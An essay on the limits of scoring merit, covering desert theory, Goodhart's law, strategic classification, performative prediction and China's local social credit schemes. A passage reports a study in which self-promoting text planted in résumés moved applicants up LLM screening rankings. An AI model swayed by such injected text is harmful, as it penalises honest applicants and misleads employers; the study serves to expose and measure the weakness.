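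A committee can use the small-improvement argument to test its judgments. It takes two candidates it cannot separate, imagines that one had done slightly more, perhaps another year of service, and compares them again. If the committee now prefers that candidate, the two were probably about equal, and equal scores would be fair. If it still cannot choose, giving each candidate a single score will misstate what the committee thinks. The committee could then rank one person above another only if that person leads under every weighting its members consider reasonable. For example, if Ana's mark for discovery rose from 2 to 3, her new record would beat her old one under any weighting that counted discovery, but she would still lose to Chi if care counted for less than about 46 percent.

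### Results, effort and motive

People can agree that someone deserves a reward without agreeing why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert gives the example of an employee who works hard, gets a lot done, is loyal, and needs more money because of illness in the family. Everyone might support a raise for this person. Writing a rule for raises is harder, because the next employee may be loyal and needy but get little done.

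Friedrich Hayek (1960) argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* that rules can reward the results of a person's work but not the merit of their conduct. He used "value" for what the work is worth to others and "merit" for what makes conduct praiseworthy, mainly effort and self-denial. An honest attempt can have great merit and fail completely, and a great success can be an accident. Judging merit would require knowing everything the person knew at the time, as well as their skill, confidence, feelings, energy and powers of attention. Hayek thought that nobody has this knowledge about other people, and that this is the main reason to let people make their own decisions. He quoted David Hume, who had argued two centuries earlier that merit is so uncertain that "no determinate rule of conduct would ever result from it".

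Hayek also doubted that rewarding effort would be desirable, even if it were possible. He argued that we want people to be as useful as they can with as little pain as possible, and therefore with as little merit as possible. He mentioned a pianist who reportedly said he would perform even if he had to pay to do it. A rule that rewarded sacrifice would give this pianist nothing, but would pay someone who played equally well and hated it. Mulligan reports that philosophers have largely abandoned effort as a basis for economic desert, though effort matters a great deal as a means of contributing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who do reward effort usually require that it serve a worthwhile goal, so even an effort rule needs some judgment of results.

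Hayek may have been too confident about results. He wrote that the value of a result is the only thing we can judge "with any degree of confidence", but in the clinic everyone knows the result and it is hard to tell who produced it. He conceded part of this, noting that as organisations grow it becomes harder to tell what each person contributed, so managers' opinions of merit will increasingly decide rewards. He thought this was acceptable as long as many organisations competed and nobody imposed "a single comprehensive scale of merit" on the whole society. That condition seems right, so it matters how many people a single scorer covers. A teacher who has known a pupil for three years can say something useful about the pupil's effort, but a scorer that covers a whole country has that much information about almost none of the people it scores.

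Anyone who wants to reward what people did with their chances also has to correct for luck. Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar, pointed out in Boston Review (2018) that a hospital in a war zone will have more deaths than one in Beverly Hills, so a fair score has to compare each hospital with what an average one would achieve in the same conditions. School districts attempt something similar when they measure teachers by their pupils' progress. With individuals, it is hard to know where to stop. A scorer could correct for poverty, then poor schooling, then ill health, then a temperament that makes steady work difficult. Some philosophers hold that people can deserve things only for what they are responsible for. If that is true, and if people are not responsible for their talents or temperaments, a full correction might leave very little to reward. But diners who are served spoiled food at a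 restaurant deserve compensation, even though they did nothing to cause it. The principle seems to fit praise for achievement better than it fits compensation, but most people still admire a singer's natural talent.

Sen thought that merit has no definite content until somebody says what goals it should serve. Durlauf (2026), in *Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy*, answers him by supplying the goals. Durlauf imagines a planner with two students, one more skilled than the other, and one place at each of two colleges, one better than the other. If merit is a reward for the skill that students already have, the stronger student gets the better college. Durlauf calls this retrospective merit. If merit means contributing to the planner's goals (prospective merit), the answer depends on the goals. Durlauf's model is general, so here are some invented figures for each student's skill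 at graduation:

| | Better college | Weaker college |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger student | 90 | 85 |
| Weaker student | 70 | 50 |

A planner who wants to produce the single most skilled graduate sends the stronger student to the better college and gets a 90. A planner who wants to do the most for the weaker student does the reverse. A planner who wants the highest total skill also does the reverse, because $85 + 70 = 155$ and $90 + 50 = 140$. In general, that last planner gives the stronger student the better place only if

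$$f(e_H, c_H) - f(e_H, c_L) \geq f(e_L, c_H) - f(e_L, c_L)$$

where $f(e,c)$ is the skill at graduation of a student who starts with skill $e$ and attends college $c$, and $H$ and $L$ stand for high and low. The left side is what the stronger student gains from the better college and the right side is what the weaker student gains. In the invented figures these gains are 5 and 20.

Durlauf answers Sen, since each goal leads to a definite rule. But the hard part is now choosing the goal, which Durlauf's planner has to supply. Prospective merit also requires more information, because the planner needs all four figures in the table even though each student will only ever attend one college. It is also quite different from desert, since the weaker student in this example gets the better place without having done anything to earn it.

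T. M. Scanlon goes further and argues that no theory of desert can explain why some citizens should get larger economic shares than others. He considers moral merit, effort, social contribution and special talent, and claims that each either is not a basis for desert or can't justify the difference. On this view, larger shares may still be fair if a just institution promised them, but then something other than desert has to justify the institution. The encyclopedia entry suggests in reply that citizens might deserve to live under such an institution because they need it to flourish. But need is not much help in ranking people by what they have contributed.

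### Late recognition and changing context

Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem in 2026 that nobody uses until 2046, when it makes a medical scanner possible. How much credit she deserved in 2026 depends on what merit rests on. If it rests on effort or skill, all the relevant facts existed from the start, and judges who gave her a low score missed them. If it rests on results, the answer is less clear. Many philosophers accept a "temporality principle", under which nobody can deserve something because of a feature they will only have later. They use it to explain why it would be wrong to punish people for crimes they have not yet committed. The principle implies that the mathematician began to deserve credit for the scanner in 2046, and that a low score in 2026 was correct. Critics of the principle reply that in 2026 she had already proved a theorem that would later be useful.

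Whoever is right, it is easy to write a rule for late credit that keeps the record open and revises the score when the results come in. Some prize committees in effect do this by waiting decades. But the mathematician needed a job in 2027, when an employer would have had to rely on a forecast, which is not the same as giving credit. Hayek thought that judging merit failed most obviously in research, because nobody knows beforehand who will succeed.

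Acts whose worth depends on context pose a different problem, because even a complete record of them can mislead. Pasquale's test case is filial piety, or devotion to one's parents, which Chinese plans for social credit proposed to reward. He asks when a nagging father deserves a shorter visit from an exasperated son, whether one of three children owes less time than an only child, and how much more a rich person owes than a poor one. A rule can include a clause for each of these circumstances, but the clauses interact. Ten circumstances that may or may not apply produce 1,024 combinations, and someone would have to decide what a visit is worth in each. Even then, the log would record the same two hours for a devoted daughter and for one who wants an inheritance, and rewarding the visits would give both another reason to come.

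Dissent is even harder to score by rule, because the dissenter disputes the standard the judges use. Meritown's officials deducted points for petitioning, and by their own standard they applied the rule correctly. A city that rewarded petitioning would have to separate useful complaints from harmful ones, and its officials would rely on the beliefs they already hold. Hayek pointed out that a nation may destroy itself by following those it regards as its best people, and that only the eventual results show which ideals were beneficial. A society that scored its critics by majority opinion would give its lowest scores to the people best placed to correct it, and to many others who were wrong.

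### From blood donations to dissent

These obstacles give a rough order, from judgments that a clerk could make with a rulebook to those that resist any rule:

| Judgment | Test that places it | What a rule would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Who has given blood most often | Would two clerks with the same file give the same answer? Yes. | Nothing |
| Who deserves the title of world chess champion | Do the rules of the contest define the merit? Yes. | Nothing, once the players accept the rules |
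| Who contributed most to a joint project | Do we know what the group would have achieved without each member? Rarely. | Estimates, and a choice of how to divide the credit |
| Whether a carer or a discoverer contributed more | Does the order survive every reasonable weighting? Often not. | A choice of weights, or permission to leave people unranked |
| Who did most with the chances they had | Can we separate effort from luck? Only in part. | A decision about what counts as luck |
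| Whose research deserves most credit | Would the verdict be the same in twenty years? Often not. | Time, and a way to revise old scores |
| Who takes best care of an ageing parent | Would learning the motive or the family history change the verdict? Yes. | A full and honest account of a private relationship |
| Who showed the most moral courage | Can anyone else know what the person feared and expected to lose? Seldom. | Access to the person's state of mind |
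| Whose dissent did the most good | Do the dissenter and the judges accept the same standard? No. | A standard that both sides accept |

The top row is at the top only because it concerns a count. Someone too ill to donate will never appear on the list, and a donor with a rare blood type may do more good with one visit than another does with five. To decide which donors deserved the most credit, the blood bank would have to answer most of the questions further down the table.

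Ranking merit is also harder than recognizing it. If a woman risks her life to hide a neighbour from a violent gang, nobody needs a theory of desert to see that she was brave. A committee would find it harder to say whether she was braver than a clerk who lost his career because he reported his employer's fraud. A scheme that only picked out clear cases could therefore be used further down the table than one that ranked everybody.

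### Does a language-model judge escape these obstacles?

A language-model judge can take context into account without a separate clause for the nagging father or the only child. But it relies on written accounts, usually from people who want a particular verdict. A daughter might spend two hours with a parent out of devotion or calculation, and her own description is mainly evidence of how well she describes the visit. The same problem arises with effort and courage. Hayek's objection was that the knowledge needed to judge merit is missing, and a model that interprets accounts better still lacks the facts that nobody wrote down.

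The model doesn't remove the need to divide credit or set weights. If it reads the files of Ana, Ben and Chi and puts Ana first, it has in effect given care a weight above 4/7, assuming it agrees with the committee's marks and adds them up. If a points table gave care a weight of 60 percent, Chi could at least see that figure and object to it.

The model's owner could partly uncover the hidden choice by experiment. They could write a few hundred pairs of invented records, vary the amounts of care and discovery, and see where the model's preference changes, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did with life stories. But in that study, the weights the model gave to different considerations shifted when it reasoned before answering, so the owner might find two weights and have to decide which one they intended. The owner could also test whether the model will leave a pair unranked. If it is instructed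 to give every person a number, it will score both the poet and the novelist, whether or not there is any fact about which is better.

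## Why do scores change the behaviour they measure?

Scores that are accurate when first published are unlikely to stay accurate, even if the committee behind them has settled every question about weights and credit. People who know that a score affects their job or their heating bill will try to raise it, and the easiest ways to raise it are often not the ones the committee intended.

### Goodhart's law

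In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that cause this, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs even if nobody reacts to the score. Suppose that a score $M$ is the sum of a person's merit $G$, as the committee defines it, and a random error. Anyone who picks the highest scorers then picks people with high merit and also people with lucky errors. If merit and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the best guess at the merit of someone who scores $m$ is

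$$E[G \mid M = m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2}\,(m - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $\sigma_G^2$ is how much merit varies and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is how much the error varies. If the two vary equally, the fraction is one half. With an average of 50, someone who scores 90 is 40 points ahead, and we should expect 20 of those points to be error. This is close to the situation of a single NeurIPS reviewer. Averaging three such reviewers would raise the genuine share of the lead to three quarters.

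*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that this form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to overcome because we can correct for the expected error. But if everyone's score is equally noisy, the correction shrinks every lead by the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged, so a committee awarding a single medal would still choose the same person.

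*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this effect is weak if errors in the scores follow a bell curve. It also shows that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme merit, then among people with the very highest scores, those who score higher tend to have less merit.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when high scores lie outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy against what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Similarly, a town might find that residents who volunteer five hours a week do more good than those who volunteer one, but it can't infer from this how much good a resident who logs sixty hours does.

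Causal Goodhart occurs when the people running a scheme intervene in a way that breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, pupils' scores on two school tests may be correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains every pupil in test-taking, that difference shrinks, and a pupil's score on one test predicts their score on the other less well.

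In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit a measure to serve their own goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Researchers who buy citations do something similar, as do employees who run AI tools only to climb a leaderboard of AI usage.

### Moving effort to what counts

People can also distort a score without cheating, by concentrating on what it measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the tested skills instead.

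Suppose that a worker has ten hours, of which $m$ go to tasks that someone measures and $u$ to tasks that nobody measures. The value of the work is

$$V = \sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}, \qquad m + u = 10$$

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on the same kind of task adds less than the one before. The score is the number of measured hours.

| Measured hours (the score) | Unmeasured hours | Value | Change in value |
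|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 | −0.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | −5% |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | −11% |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | −29% |

A worker who cares only about the score moves from an even split to spending all ten hours on measured tasks, which doubles the score but reduces the value of the work by 29 percent. Moving the last hour does more damage than moving the first four combined, so a worker who also cares about the job and moves only an hour or two does little harm. The reward might persuade people to work longer, but someone who did only measured tasks would need 20 hours to match the value of ten hours split evenly.

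In this example the unmeasured work is useful but not essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a house renovation whose owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without the things the owner can't measure, the best contract pays a fixed sum and no bonus. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all of the builder's attention to speed. The proof assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus, and that an hour spent on one task is as tiring as an hour spent on another. The case for a bonus is stronger if doing one task makes another easier. For example, a teacher who has drilled the basics may find it easier to teach pupils to think.

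Their other remedy is to give one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and someone else the remaining tasks. An employer can divide work this way, but a town that scores its residents can't assign volunteering to one neighbour and kindness to another.

Shifting effort towards what is scored doesn't always leave people worse off. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a world where only happiness and beauty matter and limited resources force a trade-off between them. Planners can measure only happiness, so they maximise it, which drives beauty to zero and leaves a total value of 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 units of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, a total of 4. Scoring is therefore most dangerous where people already do a lot of good that nobody records.

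### Changing the record

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, after the title of a paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), *Strategic Classification*. The scorer announces a rule, and people then alter their records in response. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) writes the choice facing a person whose true record is $u$ as

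$$\max_{v}\;\big[\text{Value}(h(v)) - \text{Cost}(u, v)\big]$$

where $v$ is the record they present and $h(v)$ is the verdict on it. In plain words, people change their records as long as the better verdict is worth the trouble.

Suppose a town gives an award, worth 10 units of effort, to anyone with at least 70 points, and that faking each extra point takes one unit of effort. Everyone who truly has 60 points or more will present at least 70. The town can again limit the award to people who truly have 70 or more by raising the bar to 80, since faking more than 10 points takes more effort than the award is worth. But a resident with exactly 70 points then spends 10 units of effort to win an award worth 10, and an honest resident with 75 points who won't fake any gets nothing. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) draws attention to this kind of burden on honest people who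 deserve a good result, which a scorer that checks only its own accuracy would miss.

The example also assumes that faking costs everyone the same. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) question that assumption in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. If each point costs a rich resident half a unit and a poor resident two units, the rich resident can climb from 60 to 80, while the poor one can climb only from 72 to 77. The award then goes to the rich resident, who has the weaker record.

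Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) explain in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* why keeping the rule secret is a poor defence. People can work out much of the rule from the decisions it produces, and secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

When a language model ranks people, changing the record can take almost no effort. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. Some of the résumés included a short piece of self-promoting text that added no qualifications. When all ten applicants had the same experience and only one used the text, that applicant rose by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini. A more forceful version raised the applicant by 4.1 places with DeepSeek and 2.4 with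 GPT-4o-mini. Because there are only ten places, the text can't move everyone up. The advantage shrank as more applicants used it, and with DeepSeek it had almost vanished by the time about 80 percent did.

In another test, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had five years. With DeepSeek as the judge, the more forceful text raised a less experienced applicant by 6.5 places on average. Nobody can start lower than tenth, so these applicants must have finished in place 3.5 or better on average, ahead of some applicants with twice their experience. Baxi and colleagues describe such upsets as occasional, which seems too mild for this case.

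The experiment used two models that are now well behind the best ones, covered only one job, and measured quality only by years of experience. It did not test a mixed pool in which everyone used the text, so it is unclear whether experience would then decide the ranking again. Under this pattern, each applicant still gains most by using the text before the others do, and honest applicants lose places in the meantime.

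### Scores that make themselves true

A score can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), *Performative Prediction*, a bank decides that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative, and measure how wrong a model is by

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\;\ell(Z; \theta)$$

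Here $\theta$ is the model's settings, $\ell$ is the size of its error on a case $Z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the population that results once people act on its predictions. The choice of model therefore affects the population, which stays fixed in ordinary statistics.

Some figures for a coin-flipping example in the same paper illustrate this effect. Suppose that without scoring, 60 percent of one group of borrowers and 40 percent of another would repay, and that for every point by which the bank's forecast differs from 50 percent, the actual repayment rate moves 0.3 points in the same direction. The bank forecasts 60 percent for the better group and gives it cheap loans, so 63 percent repay. When it raises its forecast to 63 percent, 63.9 percent repay. The forecasts eventually settle at about 64.3 percent for this group and 35.7 percent for the other, where they match the actual repayment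 rates. The bank's model now looks perfectly calibrated, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to almost 29.

A bank that wanted only to minimise its average squared error would go further and forecast 75 percent for the better group, of whom 67.5 percent would then repay, and 25 percent for the other, of whom 32.5 percent would. These forecasts are too extreme, but they push one group's repayment rate up and the other's down, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, or finding patterns that already exist, from steering, or changing the population. Either can reduce a model's error, so low error alone doesn't show that the model has learned anything about people.

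Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating settles if people respond mildly enough and the error measure is well behaved. Otherwise, it may never settle. They also show that strategic classification is a special case of their framework. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in stating that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. But people act on most scores of merit. If a committee gives a young researcher a high score and a laboratory, she will probably publish more than a rival who got neither, and the committee will take this as proof that it chose well.

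*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) denies that performative prediction is just Goodhart's law under a new name. Under Goodhart's law, a measure gets worse when it becomes a target, but the bank's forecasts grew more accurate as the borrowers' prospects moved apart.

### Adopting the score as a goal

In the cases so far, the people being scored knew what they wanted and treated the score as a way to get it. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) considers people who start to want the score itself. One couple on a long European holiday refused to go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because they had not met their daily Fitbit targets. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

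Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters a simplified version of them in their surroundings, usually a number, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their decisions. This can happen without the person saying that their values have changed. For example, an academic may sincerely claim to care about truth but judge every article by its citations.

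Sociologists call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. The best evidence comes from US law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, whose work Nguyen draws on, studied after the magazine US News and World Report began to rank the schools. Law schools used to have different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving nearby poor communities. A school that kept a mission the ranking formula didn't count fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave in and worked on the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates, which counted most in the formula. *Rating the Rankings* (2009) points out that competition for rank pushes schools to spend heavily on improving their numbers, whether or not the spending improves education.

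Nguyen argues that schools and students responded differently to the rankings. Administrators may have kept their old values and given in to pressure. But most of the applicants Espeland and Sauder studied seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake, and took it for granted that they should attend the "best" school on the list. Before the rankings, choosing a school had often made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be.

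Value capture can happen without a reward. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life, and its creators warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments still became intensely interested in improving their rank, even though no concrete benefit depended on it.

Value capture is harder to criticise when people choose it. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want the motivation, and they do walk more. Nguyen objects that people should fit their values to their own lives and communities, whereas in value capture "we buy our values off the rack". Institutions need numbers that are stable and easy to compare, so the values they offer leave out whatever is hard to count. Nguyen does not object to someone who uses a step count for a few months, asks whether they feel healthier, and drops it if they don't.

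Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but doubts that distortion alone explains it, since every proxy distorts and some are still worth using. One remedy Neth suggests is to pursue a proxy only until things seem to be getting worse overall, then look for a better one. This requires people to judge how things are going without relying on the score. Value capture weakens that ability, so a community that has adopted a score as its goal may be the last to notice that the score has failed.

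### When gaming is real improvement

A student who studies because there is an exam learns something, and a restaurant that cooks better food to improve its ratings benefits its customers. Much of the work on strategic classification treats every response to a score as cheating, but Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a scorer can get people to respond in these ways.

In one of their examples, a teacher sets a test and homework. Students can study, which improves both marks, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 4 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 4 to the homework. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study raises the final grade by 3 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 2, so students study. If the test counts for 90 percent, an hour of cheating raises the grade by 3.6 points, so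 students cheat. The teacher can prevent both cheating and copying by giving the test a weight between 25 and 75 percent.

Now suppose cheating becomes easier, perhaps because a chatbot does the work, and each kind adds 7 points an hour. A student who spends half an hour on each kind gains 3.5 points on both marks, more than an hour of studying would add to either. No choice of weights can then make studying the better option. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever people can improve what the scorer sees by moving effort from wanted to unwanted activities, no rule that rewards higher marks will get them to do the wanted ones. Otherwise, some rule will work, and a weighted sum is enough.

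*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which real improvement carries over into later rounds but gaming doesn't. If everything a student learns this term still counts next term, an hour of study earns a total of 6 points on each mark, compared with 3.5 for an hour of cheating. A score that follows people for years may therefore encourage more real improvement than a single test, though it also gives them more time to adopt the score as their goal.

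Some responses to a score are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare tool that counted a family's past use of public services when rating its risk. Families might stop claiming food stamps or public housing for fear of a bad rating. They would not be deceiving anyone, and their children would be worse off.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition is hard to meet when a language-model judge relies on people's own accounts of their work. If an hour spent polishing the account improves the verdict more than an hour of work does, giving the judge new instructions for weighing the account is unlikely to help. The judge's owner would need evidence unaffected by polishing, such as a record kept by someone else.

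## What did China's local social credit schemes score, and with what effects?

Several Chinese cities have tried to score residents using reports from police forces, banks and neighbourhood staff, with a government office adding up the points. China has no national system that gives every citizen a score, although people outside the country often assume that these schemes belong to one. Jeremy Daum, who translates and studies Chinese law, explained in a debate on the site of GLOBALCIT, a citizenship research network, that no high-level Chinese legal document on social credit mentions such a score. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the German think tank MERICS, adds that an all-encompassing score was not part of the original plan.

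The word "social" in "social credit" has probably misled people. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, officials chose it in 2002 to replace "national" because they wanted society rather than the government to build the system. The main aim was to make companies obey the law, and "social" did not refer to how people treat one another. The government never clearly defined "credit". When researchers asked local officials in 2019 what the system was, one answered "I really can't figure it out" and hoped the researchers could explain it.

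### Four systems with one name

SCCEI divides social credit into four systems, which different bodies run for different purposes:

| System | Who runs it | What it records | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Courts and regulators | Serious breaches of the law, such as fraud or defying a court order | Bans on flights and fast trains, loss of subsidies or professional licences |
| Financial credit records | The central bank | Loans and payments, and also court defaults, official penalties and utility bills | Lenders grant or refuse credit |
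| Commercial scores | Technology companies | Shopping and other consumer behaviour | Little today, and use is voluntary |
| City points schemes | Local governments | Everyday conduct, from volunteering to rubbish disposal | Discounts, promotion prospects, police monitoring |

The blacklists have the harshest consequences. At least ten million people are on one, and about nine million of them are on the Supreme People's Court's list of people who refuse to obey a court order. The courts credit this list with recovering billions from defaulters. But The China Story describes companies that were listed for failing to pay a fine of 500 yuan (about $70), after which their executives could not fly or leave the country. MERICS reports that some public schools turned away children whose parents were on the list.

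The central bank's credit records cover far more people and work much like those in other countries. In the southeastern province of Fujian, they hold data on 32.97 million people, according to the provincial newspaper 福建日报's report *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026). Courts there added people to the blacklist about 94,000 times between the start of 2025 and August 2026.

The best-known commercial score is Zhima Credit, or Sesame Credit, the Alipay service that counted buying diapers in a user's favor. Five percent of a user's score depended on their friends' scores. In 2017 the central bank refused to license it for official credit scoring. The bank objected that Alibaba, whose subsidiary ran the score, was also the lender, the payment service and the marketplace.

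City points schemes come closest to the picture that foreigners have, and they are rare. SCCEI counts 19 of them in about 330 cities.

### The trial in Suining

Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, ran one of the earliest schemes, in 2010. Cristianini and Scantamburlo report that residents started with 1,000 points and lost 50 for a drunk-driving conviction, 35 for having a child without family planning permission, and 30 to 50 for failing to repay a loan. They could recover the points after two to five years.

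Chinese newspapers criticised the scheme, and some commentators compared its grades to the "good citizen" certificates that Japanese forces issued during their wartime occupation. Despite this criticism, some other places in the following years scored residents on whether they quarrelled with neighbours or set off fireworks at forbidden times.

### Meritown's rulebook

Meritown's scheme has 389 rules and covers a wider range of behaviour than any other in China. Officials consider it a national model. For their 2024 study of the scheme, Liu and Rona-Tas read the 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, observed three communities, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022. They also searched two databases of Chinese law to see which of the scored offences were already illegal.

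An office under the city's Communist Party secretary and mayor runs the scheme and ties each adult's score to their national ID. Everyone starts with 1,000 points, which earns an A on a scale of eight grades from AAA to D. Traffic police and banks share their records, while staff of village and residential committees report everyday behaviour, such as how people dispose of their rubbish. Residents can appeal online.

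The 124 rewards are for donations, volunteering, government work, honours and reporting problems. Of the 265 penalties, 66 percent are for conduct that laws or regulations already punish. The city added the other penalties, about 90, on its own authority.

A quarter of the 71 severe offences, which lower a resident's letter grade at once, are political, more than in any other category. Only a tenth are moral. Most of the political offences in the rulebook involve petitioning the local government. The scoring office answers to the mayor and the party secretary, so residents who complain about the city's leaders risk a penalty from an office those leaders control. Someone who sees only the lower grade cannot tell whether the resident cheated a business partner or asked the city to fix something.

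The rules also change with the city's priorities. When Meritown ran a campaign for civic engagement, it added rewards for volunteering. During the COVID pandemic, it began deducting 10 points for behaviour such as not wearing a mask and awarding 100 for helping with disease control. Other cities similarly blacklisted people who evaded quarantine or hid where they had travelled. Local governments had good reasons to act fast in an epidemic, but because the rules changed, Meritown scores from 2019 and 2021 aren't comparable and can't show whether a resident has become a better citizen.

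### What it costs to abuse a relative

SCCEI's figures for offsetting family abuse, 300 hours of volunteering for 50 points, don't fit the usual rate that the same digest gives for volunteering. At 2 points per 10 hours, the total would be

$$300 \times \frac{2}{10} = 60$$

so a resident would need only 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work, to make up for the abuse. The city may give a separate award for long service, or one of the figures may be wrong. Here are some of Meritown's other rules, converted at the usual rate:

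| Act | Points | Equivalent in hours of volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with disease control | +100 | 500 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 | 250 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 | 250 |
| Tutoring privately while teaching at a public school | −20 | 100 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 | 50 |

Someone who helped with disease control and later abused a relative twice would be back at 1,000 points, with an A. Someone whose company failed in a recession would lose as many points as someone who beat a child, whereas a court would consider each person's intent and circumstances.

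A bigger penalty would not solve this, because enough hours could still cancel it. If abuse took 500 points off a resident's score, 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, would restore them. Anyone who thinks the two acts have no common scale would accept only a direct cut in the letter grade, as for drunk driving.

Chinese critics have made a similar complaint about good deeds. *‘Credit Is a Basket’* (2024), an anthropological article, examines disputes over whether donating blood should count towards social credit. People argued about whether it could be compared with other indicators of trust, and whether a moral deed should bring financial advantages. The title comes from a popular criticism that the system is a basket into which officials can put anything they like.

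### Who the rules favour

In Meritown, 81 percent of the 124 rewards and 67 percent of the 265 penalties apply to everybody. Probably counting only the rules that single out particular groups, rural residents get 6 percent of the opportunities for rewards and face 28 percent of the penalties, while urban residents get 48 percent and face 12 percent. If so, the gap is smaller than it sounds, because one or two rewards and about 24 penalties would be specific to rural residents, and about 11 rewards and 10 penalties to urban residents.

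Even this smaller gap would make comparisons unfair, because two people who behave equally well can get different scores if one of them lives in a village. If a city found lower scores among its farmers, the difference would partly be a result of its scoring rules.

Government employees have more ways to earn and lose points than anyone else. They can lose points for playing cards at work or showing a bad attitude to the public. Ordinary residents depend mostly on small rewards, such as points for volunteering, so they take much longer to reach AAA. This gives officials an advantage under rules that the city government writes, though it also monitors them more closely.

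### Approval, evasion and indifference

*Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of the social effects of AI, reported that the Chinese public generally saw the social credit system as good for society. This is plausible, since complaints about fraud, unsafe food and lack of trust were widespread at the time. But people who want the government to punish sellers of fake medicine may not want it to score how they sort their rubbish. The review also came out before the pandemic, when criticism grew because many local governments used social credit to enforce rules such as mask-wearing.

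Liu's doctoral dissertation on Meritown, *Governing Everything*, draws on fieldwork and gives a less flattering picture. It found that agencies collected data only on certain groups and for selected purposes. The state needed semi-official and private helpers to run the scheme, and they reshaped it to suit their own interests. Officials wanted evidence that they governed well, which influenced what went into the records. Residents kept challenging what the scores meant. The dissertation compares the resulting data to a zoo, a controlled environment that leaves out most of what happens in the wild.

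The people who keep the score can game it too. A record kept by a neighbour or an official is harder for the resident to exaggerate, but the record-keeper may also have a target to meet. If a city reports that volunteering has doubled, residents may be helping each other more, or staff may just be logging more volunteer hours.

About 90 percent of Rongcheng's residents once held an A rating under the city's scheme. The city later made the scheme fully voluntary and scored fewer kinds of behaviour. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more. Once participation was optional, the benefits may have been too small to make collecting points worthwhile.

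It is unclear whether cities' point systems ever made people behave better. The China Story casts doubt on whether social credit as a whole had the effect the government wanted. The most concrete success of social credit, the money recovered from defaulters, came from a court blacklist that does not assign scores.

### From penalties to perks

Chinese lawyers objected that "credit" had come to cover minor misconduct, such as eating on the subway, and that the blacklists restricted people's rights without justification. In July 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body, ordered local governments to use personal points only for rewards. Meritown evidently did not comply at once, because it penalized people for not wearing masks during the pandemic, which began months later. At the end of 2020 the central government limited blacklisting to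 severe violations of the law and threatened to abolish pilots that broke the rules. Local governments cancelled or quietly abandoned most of their experiments over the next few years.

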